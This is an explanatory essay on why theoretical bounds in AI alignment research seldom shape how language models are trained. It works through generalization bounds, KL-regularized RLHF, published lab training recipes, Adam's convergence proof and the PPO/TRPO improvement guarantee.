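# Why theoretical bounds in alignment papers rarely change how models are trained

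## What a theoretical bound says and how it could affect training

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make trained models behave as their developers and users intend. In the mathematical part of this research, an author describes a simplified version of training, states some assumptions, and proves an upper or lower limit, called a bound, on a quantity of interest such as the share of bad answers. Alignment papers contain many bounds, but few have visibly changed how anyone trains a model. Some of those few are in daily use. To see why some bounds affect training and most don't, it helps to know what happens in a training run and what a bound consists of.

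### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token in an enormous body of text, given the tokens before it.

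A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

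That further training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but switches the data to well-written example conversations. In many recipes, preference training comes next. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to score responses. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this pattern in 2022 with about 10,000 instruction examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. In 2024, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs, according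 to Lambert.

Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model family, the reward for a mathematics problem comes from comparing the answer with the known solution, and code earns a reward only if it passes every test. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), its team used no learned reward model at this stage because every prompt had a programmatic check and the noise in a learned reward model could have dominated the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, reports that developers often skip preference training altogether in reasoning and agent work. A theorem about the errors of learned reward models doesn't apply to a training run without one.

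Most theorems about preference training concern a single formula, and it needs some vocabulary. Theorists call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability. The base model, or reference model, is the model as it stood before the training under discussion. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ base model).

This is the KL-regularized objective, in the notation of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the responses the policy writes, and its unit is the nat. If the policy always gives one particular response that the base model gave one time in ten, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the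 base model gave that response one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats.

The penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the actual quality of the response. A policy that moves far from the base model can find bad responses that score well. Developers choose λ before training, so it is a hyperparameter, like the learning rate. A large λ keeps the policy close to the base model.

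### The parts of a bound

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on 10,000 conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is e, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). Setting exp(−en) equal to 0.05 gives en = ln 20 ≈ 3, so e ≈ 3/n. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. This means that if the true rate were higher, the test would find no failures less than 5% of the time.

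Every bound has the same parts as this small one. One is the quantity it limits, which here is the rate of failures that the developer's grader can recognize. The theorem doesn't cover failures that the grader misses.

The bound assumes that the developer draws the conversations independently, from the same mix that real users will bring, and does not change the model afterwards. If the 10,000 conversations are 100 templates with the names changed, and all the conversations from a template pass or fail together, then n is 100 and the bound is 3 in 100.

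The constant 3 in this formula is explicit, but many bounds contain constants whose values are not given. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, states a standard theorem whose error bound contains "a universal constant C". The theorem establishes that C exists but does not give its value, so nobody can compute the bound for a particular model from the theorem alone.

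Finally, a user must plug in values. Here these are the number of tests and the confidence level, and the developer knows both. Other theorems are harder to use. One bound in Zhao, on the capacity of a neural network, contains the factor (cA)^(L(L+1)), where A limits the size of the weights entering each unit, L is the number of layers and c is another unspecified constant. With 32 layers and cA equal to just 2, the factor is about 10³¹⁸.

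A developer can act on a bound of 3 in 10,000. For a service with a million conversations a day, the failure-free test is still compatible with up to about 300 failures daily. If that is too many, the developer can go back to training or keep testing. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 test conversations with no failures.

Alignment theorems usually require stronger assumptions than a test does. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, which it describes as a widely used assumption. It also assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Classical learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Gan,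 Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, conclude that this assumption fails to capture the mixed web text on which developers train. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, had to treat whole documents as their units because the tokens inside a document depend on each other.

### The same argument for a model with seven billion parameters

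The test result above holds for one model, fixed before the test. Suppose the developer instead tests ten versions and keeps one that had no failures. Any of the ten could have passed by luck, so the calculation must add up ten chances: 10 × exp(−en) = 0.05, which gives en = ln 200, or about 5.3. The bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 5.3 in 10,000. Adding up the chances like this is called the union bound. The result grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so testing a thousand would raise it to about 10 in 10,000.

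Training is also a choice among candidates. The algorithm picks one setting of the parameters out of all the settings that the computer can store, and it picks by looking at the data. The textbook finite-class generalization bound applies the union bound to all of them at once. If there are M possible models and n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the models satisfies

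true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 2M + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single fixed model's error on the sample differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Multiplying this by M, setting the result equal to δ, and solving for ε gives the bound.

A reward model might have 7 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, and be trained on one million comparisons. Its error is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the wrong response the higher score.

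- The parameters take up 7 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, so M is 2 raised to that power.
- ln M is 1.12 × 10¹¹ × 0.693, or about 7.8 × 10¹⁰. The terms for the confidence level add about 4 to this and make no difference.
- Dividing by 2n, which is two million, gives about 38,800.
- The square root of 38,800 is about 197.

So even if the model gets every training comparison right, the theorem guarantees only that its error on new comparisons is at most about 197. This is true but vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1 and tossing a coin would give 0.5. It would take about 39 billion comparisons to bring the bound down to 1, and about 155 billion to match the coin. A sharper version of the bound, which applies when some model in the class is perfect, doesn't help here. It divides ln M by n without taking a square root, which gives about 77,600 for this reward model. It improves on the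 textbook bound only when ln M is small relative to n.

This doesn't show that the reward model is bad, because the union bound accounts for every setting of the parameters, including those that training would never reach. As Zhao points out, worst-case counting ignores the structure of the data and the path that training takes, and many networks with far more parameters than examples still do well on new data. The bound is smaller if the trained model has a short description. With a million comparisons, a bound of 0.1 would require a description that fits into about 3.6 kilobytes, while the raw parameters take up 14 gigabytes. Lotfi and colleagues used this kind of compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the same approach for checkable rewards.

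Older proof techniques remain common in alignment papers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a guarantee for models that train on their own judgments, using a union bound over a finite grid of policies. The size of the grid depends on the dimension of the policy class, so the union bound weakens the guarantee only modestly for a class with a few dimensions but probably makes it useless for one with billions. *VRM* (2026) bounds how often a reward model misranks a pair of responses, assuming that the pairs are independent draws from one distribution. But the policy is later trained to produce responses that score well, and these may not resemble the pairs in the dataset.

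### Guarantees, lower bounds and impossibility results

The bounds discussed so far guarantee that the outcome will be no worse than a given level if their assumptions hold. Theorists also prove limits on what can be achieved, and developers have to interpret those differently.

A lower bound is a limit that no method can beat. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning to sort inputs into two classes. For any algorithm trained on fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 1/8 or more.

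An impossibility result is more drastic, because under its assumptions no method reaches the goal, whatever resources it uses. Zhao gives the example of the family of rules that answer yes or no according to the sign of sin(ax), where a is the only adjustable number. One can choose any number of points such that, for every pattern of answers on them, some value of a produces that pattern. So no algorithm can learn this family from a limited number of examples if it has to succeed for every possible distribution of inputs.

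Both of these are worst-case results. They show that at least one case fitting the assumptions is bad, but the developer's own task may be very different from that case. An average-case result would describe what typically happens, which is closer to what a developer wants to know, but proving one requires assumptions about what is typical. A developer who meets an impossibility result can therefore either give up the goal or find an assumption that fails in practice and work in settings where it fails. It is usually worth looking for such an assumption before giving up.

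### Four routes from a theorem to a training run

The figure of 197 depends only on the number of parameters, the bits per parameter, the number of comparisons and the confidence level. It stays the same whatever learning rate, loss function or λ the developer picks, so the developer can't use it to choose between them. A theorem can affect a training run in four ways.

- It can fix a number. The linear scaling rule ties the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to the batch size, the number of examples behind each step. Larger batches give less noisy estimates of the right direction, so the steps can be longer. Lambert cites this rule in comparing two open models: OLMo 2 used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning, and Olmo 3 used five to eight times as much, partly because its software fitted more useful text into each batch. On this route the theory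 has to get the size of the number roughly right.

- It can supply a loss or an algorithm. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. Its inventors derived its loss function from the solution of the KL-regularized objective. Here the numbers in a theorem matter much less. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, descends from a guarantee of steady improvement whose numbers its designers dropped.

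- It can show developers what to measure. KL divergence appears in the theory as a penalty term, but it is also something a team can track while a run is under way. Lambert notes that much of the study of RLHF goes into how best to spend a "KL budget", a permitted distance from the starting model. The three-in-10,000 calculation belongs here too, since it tells a developer how many tests to run.

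- It can rule an option out. Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that earn a reward. If every attempt earns zero, the reward term of the update is an average of zeros, and the run teaches the model nothing, however long it lasts. The proof is one line, but it excludes a plan that a team might otherwise try, which is to start reinforcement learning on tasks that the model never solves. In a case that *What Broke & Why* describes, the remedy was a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, after which some attempts passed and reinforcement learning had something to work with.

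## How laboratories choose their training methods

Some developers publish their training recipes and explain their choices, so readers can count how often they justify a choice with a theoretical bound. Six recent reports are detailed enough for this. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), documents an open model family from raw data to final checkpoint. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) come from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) comes from its competitor Moonshot AI. The last two are the *Mellum2 Technical Report* and *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe that uses open data and no new human labels.

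Most of these teams use a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far.

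### Reasons given in six recipes

A team can justify a training choice with a theorem, an ablation (a run with one thing changed) or precedent. The reports also contain short mathematical arguments that prove much less than a theorem about training would, and observations from training runs for which the team doesn't describe a controlled comparison.

| Recipe | Choice | Reason given | Kind of reason |
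|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Data mix for supervised fine-tuning | Each dataset, added to a small base mix, helped on at least one test | Ablation |
| *Olmo 3* | A stage of DPO before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than straight after fine-tuning | Ablation |
| *Olmo 3* | No KL penalty | Common practice; no over-optimization or instability followed | Precedent, observation |
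| *Olmo 3* | Higher upper limit for clipping | Allows larger updates, as an earlier paper proposed | Precedent |
| *Olmo 3* | No division of advantages by the group's standard deviation | Division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions | Mathematical argument, precedent |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Corrected estimate of the KL penalty | Removes a bias from the gradient | Mathematical argument |
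| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Different KL strength for each domain | Mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none | Observation |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Same cut-off for unlikely tokens in sampling and training | Reweighting old samples requires both policies to choose from the same tokens | Mathematical argument, observation |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | No training on below-average responses from a policy that is now far away | Improved stability in some settings | Observation |
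| *DeepSeek-V4* | GRPO settings | Close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models | Precedent |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | KL computed over the whole vocabulary when merging specialist models | Less noisy gradients and steadier training | Mathematical argument, observation |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Clipping that ignores the sign of the advantage | Essential for stability in long tasks with tools; similar to other recent methods | Observation, precedent |
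| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Alternating phases with and without a token budget | Cut output by 25–30% on an earlier model with little loss of quality | Ablation |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Rewards from programs only | Noise in a learned reward model could dominate training | Practical argument |
| *Rufus-Air* | A published reward model | Other people can reproduce the run | Practical argument |

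None of the fifteen reasons is a bound, but four are at least partly mathematical, and the team can compute every quantity in those four arguments from its own logs. One example is the division by the standard deviation. If four of eight responses are correct, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.5, or 1 after division. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875, or about 2.65 after division. Division therefore raises the weight of the harder question from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of the easier one. This calculation involves no constant of unknown size. DeepSeek's formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) included the division, but its formula a year later only subtracts the average.

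The table probably understates how much theory is in these recipes, because a method copied from an earlier paper may itself draw on theory. DPO and PPO both have roots in theory, and GRPO takes its clipping from PPO. A team that copies DPO or GRPO cites the earlier paper and doesn't need to mention the mathematics. The table also counts only published choices, so it leaves out any idea that someone decided not to try because of a theorem.

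In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the theorists Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They argue for more theory, so they had no reason to play down its influence. The exceptions they list include rules for carrying settings over from small models to large ones and some theoretically motivated optimizers.

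### What closed laboratories leave out

All six recipes come from developers who chose to publish. Outsiders learn about GPT, Claude and Gemini mostly from system cards and technical reports, which focus on what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The questions covered who chose the objectives and how developers picked prompts, filtered the data and used it in training.

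In documents up to September 2025, Chalkidis found that developers agreed on broad aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but rarely specified which takes priority when they conflict. Developers explained fairly well how they used preference data, but gave poor descriptions of how they selected prompts and filtered data. These are basic facts about a training run, so a reader is even less likely to find finer details, such as the reason for a particular KL coefficient.

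The evidence suggests that theoretical bounds rarely change published training recipes, but it can't show whether the same is true of closed ones. A closed laboratory might have a theory group that uses bounds to set hyperparameters every week, or it might run only ablations, and its system card would look much the same. Even an open report is written afterward, when a team may find a tidier reason for a choice than the one it had at the time.

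### The KL penalty in reasoning training

The KL penalty is a good test of how developers treat a term that theorists care about. It guards against errors in the proxy reward. When a program checks the answers, there are fewer errors to exploit, so developers should need the penalty less. Many have weakened it in that setting, but the reasons they give are mostly about performance.

At the end of 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the GRPO objective with a KL penalty toward a reference model. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, still presents reward minus a KL penalty as the general objective for training on checkable answers. In practice, the penalty's coefficient varies. It is 0.001 in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) and zero in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026). GRPO averages the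 penalty over the tokens of a response, so with a coefficient of 0.001, a drift of one nat on every token would lower the objective by 0.001, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1.

Ai2 dropped the penalty from *Olmo 3*. It cites three earlier projects that did the same, and reports that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates and didn't lead to over-optimization or unstable training. This is a weaker test of the theory than it may seem, since about a fifth of the reasoning model's reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, where another language model scored the responses and the reward was therefore still a proxy.

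One result in the report might be a sign of over-optimization. On AlpacaEval, a chat test with a language model as judge, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after 2,300 steps. Repeated evaluations of one model differ by about 1.2 points. Over the same period, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1. But the drop could also come from a training mix weighted toward mathematics and instructions, and the smaller 7-billion-parameter model gained slightly on AlpacaEval. Two long runs that differed only in the penalty would distinguish between these explanations.

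DeepSeek instead repaired the KL penalty in V3.2. A training program can't compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. The usual estimate for one token is r − ln r − 1, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. If the tokens come from the current policy, the average of this estimate is exactly the KL divergence. But the gradient also has to account for how changing the policy changes which tokens are sampled. Without that part, the average gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

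Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the current policy gives it 0.001. Their ratio r is 100, and the usual estimate of the KL penalty pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of r − 1, or 99. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that wrote the response. When these two policies coincide, the weight falls to ln r, or about 4.6. According to DeepSeek, the very large weights had produced noisy updates that accumulated and made training unstable. In this case, a few lines of calculus changed the code of a large training run. DeepSeek then set the strength of the corrected penalty by experiment, finding that different domains benefited from different strengths and that mathematics could do better with little or no penalty.

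Moonshot kept a penalty on changes to the policy but measures them from the previous policy instead of the base model. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, the loss contains τ times the square of ln(π/π_old), where π is a token's probability under the current policy, π_old is its probability under the previous one, and τ is a hyperparameter. A token whose probability doubles or halves incurs the same penalty, about 0.48τ. Since π_old is replaced as training proceeds, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the base model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the earlier Kimi loss from the KL-regularized objective. The derivation takes the condition that the best policy satisfies, squares the amount by which the current policy violates it, and drops a term that practitioners usually ignore. Moonshot later added per-token clipping because it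 found this essential in practice.

In November 2026, nine months after that report, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gave a convergence result for a Kimi-style algorithm and a theorem on "coverage collapse" under reinforcement learning with a fixed reference. Coverage is, roughly, the probability that a policy still assigns to good responses. The paper studies resetting the reference as a remedy, and Moonshot had already done something close to this with its moving anchor.

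By *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek had replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. It first trains more than ten specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains. The final model then writes its own responses, and training minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences from this model to the specialists. The KL divergence is now the whole objective at this stage, and it pulls the model toward the specialists instead of keeping it near the base model.

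### Adam and its faulty proof

Laboratories can also give practical results more weight than proofs for years, as they did with Adam, the optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. An optimizer turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter with large gradients doesn't automatically get large updates. A setting called β₂ determines how slowly older squared gradients lose weight in the second average.

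The original Adam paper included a convergence theorem for convex problems, in which the loss surface is a single valley. The theorem never covered Adam's main use, training neural networks, because their loss surfaces aren't convex. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof was also wrong. It assumed that Adam's step size never grows relative to the gradient, but the step size can grow as a large past gradient loses weight in the running average of squared gradients.

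The counterexample in "On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" has one parameter, x, between −1 and 1. In every three rounds, the gradient is C once and −1 twice, where C is larger than 2. With C equal to 10, the gradients add up to 8, so an optimizer should push x down to −1. The paper sets β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which gives Adam almost no memory of earlier gradients, and turns off the averaging of gradients. When the gradient of 10 arrives, Adam divides it by about 10 and moves x down by about one step. The next two gradients move x up by about 0.7 and 1.0 steps. Every three rounds therefore move x up by about 0.7 steps, and it ends at 1, the worst possible point.

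Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average of squares so far. In the example, this keeps the divisor near 10, and x moves down as it should. The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, and PyTorch, a widely used training library, added AMSGrad as an option that is off by default. When Sylvain Gugger and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai tested AMSGrad in 2018, they found no consistent benefit. AMSGrad also stores another number per parameter, which takes 28 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters at 32-bit precision.

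A better explanation came in 2022, when Yushun Zhang and colleagues published *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*. They pointed out that Reddi and colleagues fix Adam's settings first and then construct a problem on which those settings fail, whereas developers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed problem and a large enough β₂, Adam converges at least to the neighborhood of a point where the gradient is zero. This is consistent with the counterexample, where the same three gradients move x down by about 1.3 steps if β₂ is 0.95, the value DeepSeek used in V4.

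The 2018 theorem and its counterexample were correct, but neither described the settings in use. Developers had already trained so many models with Adam that the failure of its proof gave them little reason to switch. They have since been willing to switch for efficiency. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, reports using a newer optimizer called Muon for most parameters and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the rest.

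### Why an ablation usually wins

Developers want to know whether a change improves their model on their chosen tests, and they can find out by running an ablation. To use a theorem, they must first find out whether its assumptions hold, which can be harder than the original problem. For example, a theorem may assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but no one can measure the true reward directly, so no straightforward experiment would confirm the assumption.

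Small ablations also take little compute. *Olmo 3* describes supervised fine-tuning experiments in which Ai2 started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and trained a separate model for each addition of up to 100,000 more. The full dataset has about 2.3 million. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute. One run of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 15 days, and a repeat on improved infrastructure took six. The 32-billion-parameter run used 28 multi-GPU machines, 20 of them only to generate responses. Ai2 states that these compute requirements prevented it from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms. It tried new algorithms mainly on mathematics, and reused the smaller model's data mix for the larger one to save compute and time.

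Ablations rest on assumptions too, chiefly that a result from a small model or a single domain will hold for larger models or other domains. They are also noisy. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Ai2 measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between repeated evaluations of the same model. The difference between two single evaluations then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so an apparent gain of two points may be noise. Theory might be most useful for the expensive choices that a team can't ablate, where teams now often follow precedent.

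Developers will also adopt a fix without knowing why it works. During the pretraining of V4, DeepSeek ran into spikes in the loss. The model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek found that the spikes went away if the router temporarily used parameters from a slightly earlier step and the training code limited certain internal values to a range around zero. With the run already under way, DeepSeek used both techniques because they worked, although *DeepSeek-V4* calls the theory behind them an open question.

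### Publication, secrecy and speed

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, criticizes researchers for adding theorems to empirical papers to make them look authoritative, even when the theorems don't support the main claims. Steinhardt admitted doing this himself. Their other example was the paper that introduced the Adam optimizer. They thought its theorem about convex problems was perhaps unnecessary, since the paper was about training neural networks, which is a non-convex problem.

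Conferences reward experiments as well. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) and found that performance was among the values they stressed most. A theorist can satisfy reviewers with a sound proof and a small experiment that agrees with it. Testing whether the bound would change a decision in a large run takes access and computing power, and probably adds little to the chance of acceptance. That last step is conjecture, because neither study measured how acceptance relates to later use.

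Secrecy makes the problem worse for anyone outside a large laboratory. Chalkidis describes choices about values and data as often "shrouded in vagueness and industrial secrecy". A theorist who doesn't know how a company filters its prompts can't choose assumptions that match its data. Open developers also withhold information, if only for a while. When Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had not disclosed the training data or methods, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), followed later that month.

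K3 came out about five months after the K2.5 report. A proof can easily take longer than that, and the method it analyzes may change in the meantime. Someone who began analyzing DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage in December 2025 would have seen DeepSeek replace it within about half a year. V4 also dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks without a simple checker, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. A theorem that treats the reward as a fixed function, separate from the policy, doesn't describe this arrangement.

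Other parts of the recipe last much longer. DeepSeek still trains its specialist models with GRPO, which it was already using in 2024, and AdamW still uses the basic update that Kingma and Ba published in 2014. A theorist who works on one of these has years, rather than months, to give developers an answer they can still use.

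## The improvement guarantee behind PPO and why its numbers were dropped

In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proved that, under certain conditions, a change to a policy cannot make it worse. The guarantee behind proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017, goes back to this theorem.

The theorem addresses a problem in almost all reinforcement learning, which is how large a policy change the existing data can support. A program runs the current policy, records what happened, and uses the record to change the policy. The changed policy then reaches situations that the record doesn't cover well.

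### How the guarantee works

At each step the policy selects an action based on the current state and receives a reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The performance of a policy, η, is its expected total of discounted rewards.

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better it is to take action a in state s, and then follow the old policy, than to follow the old policy from the start. By definition, the old policy's own choices have an average advantage of zero. Kakade and Langford showed that

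η(new) = η(old) + average over episodes of the new policy of Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ).

The proof takes two lines. V(s) is the old policy's expected total discounted reward from state s onwards, so the advantage is the average of r + γV(next state) − V(s). Summing these terms along an episode, with discounting, cancels every V except the first and leaves the episode's total discounted reward minus V of the first state. Averaged over the new policy's episodes, this is η(new) − η(old).

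This identity is exact, but a developer can't use it directly, because the average is over states the new policy visits, while the data come from the old policy. Kakade and Langford replaced the new policy's states with the old policy's, which gives the surrogate objective L. When the two policies are equal, L and η have the same value and the same gradient, so a sufficiently small step that raises L also raises η.

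To find out how small the step must be, Kakade and Langford studied mixtures, in which the new policy follows the old one most of the time and a different policy with probability α. They proved that the surrogate's error grows only with α². But a gradient step on a neural network shifts the probabilities of all actions at once and doesn't produce a mixture. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to any pair of stochastic policies.

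The proof measures the change in policy by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let d be the largest such distance in any state, and ε the size of the largest advantage. One can run the two policies on shared random numbers so that, in any state, they pick different actions with probability at most d.

1. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2εd in size. The old policy's is zero, and the two differ only when the actions differ.
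2. The chance that the policies have disagreed at least once before step t is at most td. If they haven't, they are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error.
3. If they have, the error is the difference between two expected advantages, so it is at most 4εd. The average error at step t is therefore at most 4εtd².
4. Adding these up with their discounts gives 4εγd²/(1 − γ)², because the sum of tγᵗ is γ/(1 − γ)².

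Since d² is never larger than the KL divergence, this gives the bound that Schulman and his co-authors wanted:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals η(old). So any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must be better than the old one. An algorithm that repeatedly maximizes the right-hand side therefore produces policies that never get worse, provided it knows the advantages exactly. The KL divergence here compares each policy with the next, so it is a different term from the penalty toward the base model.

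### A coefficient of 39,600

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. The discount factor, γ, affects C the most. C would be 360 at γ = 0.9 and about 4 million at γ = 0.999.

With this coefficient, the bound cannot guarantee improvement for any update with a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state. For such an update, d is at most about 0.07, so the expected advantage in any state is at most 0.14. The discount weights add up to 100, so the surrogate can rise by at most 14, while the penalty is 396. The largest KL divergence at which even the best possible update could offset the penalty is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

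Schulman and colleagues themselves wrote that the coefficient "leads to prohibitively small steps" and built a different algorithm, TRPO, for practical use. TRPO maximizes the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed limit, which defines the trust region that TRPO is named after. They set the limit to 0.01 in all their experiments, nearly 800 times the break-even value.

TRPO departs from the theorem in two more ways. It limits the average KL divergence across states, because limiting the largest, as the theorem requires, is impractical. It also estimates advantages from samples, while the theorem assumes they are exact. The guarantee therefore no longer covers the algorithm, and the paper claims only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

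TRPO still worked well. It trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with γ = 0.99 and policies of up to about 8,000 parameters. The natural policy gradient, an older method that in effect uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit, never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward, even with its best step size. Enforcing the limit in every state was feasible on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and doing so there slowed learning somewhat.

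Two years later, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) partly closed the gap between the proof and the algorithm by proving a bound that contains the average divergence, which is what TRPO limits. The bound implies that a TRPO update can lower performance by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the KL limit and ε is now the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this comes to 1,400. But Kakade and Langford's identity already rules out a loss of more than 100 in that case, since no state contributes less than −1 and the weights add up to 100. Achiam and colleagues had justified TRPO's use of an average, but they too set aside the update that their theory guaranteed, because its steps would be too small.

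### Clipping

TRPO was awkward to use because each update solved a constrained problem with second-order information, and the method didn't work with networks that use dropout or that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted the same stability from ordinary gradient steps. The theory recommends a penalty instead of a constraint, but they could not find a single coefficient that worked well across different problems, or even throughout one training run.

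PPO instead uses the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. The surrogate for one action is r × A, where A is the action's advantage. PPO replaces this with the smaller of r × A and the same product with r clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the action's probability increases the objective until r reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the objective is flat and the action's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until r falls to 0.8. If r has moved in the wrong direction, the unclipped value is smaller, so the gradient remains and moves the policy back.

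The 2017 paper compares these options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 1 matches the best result on the task.

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |
| KL penalty adjusted during training, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Clipping to 0.8–1.2 | 0.82 |

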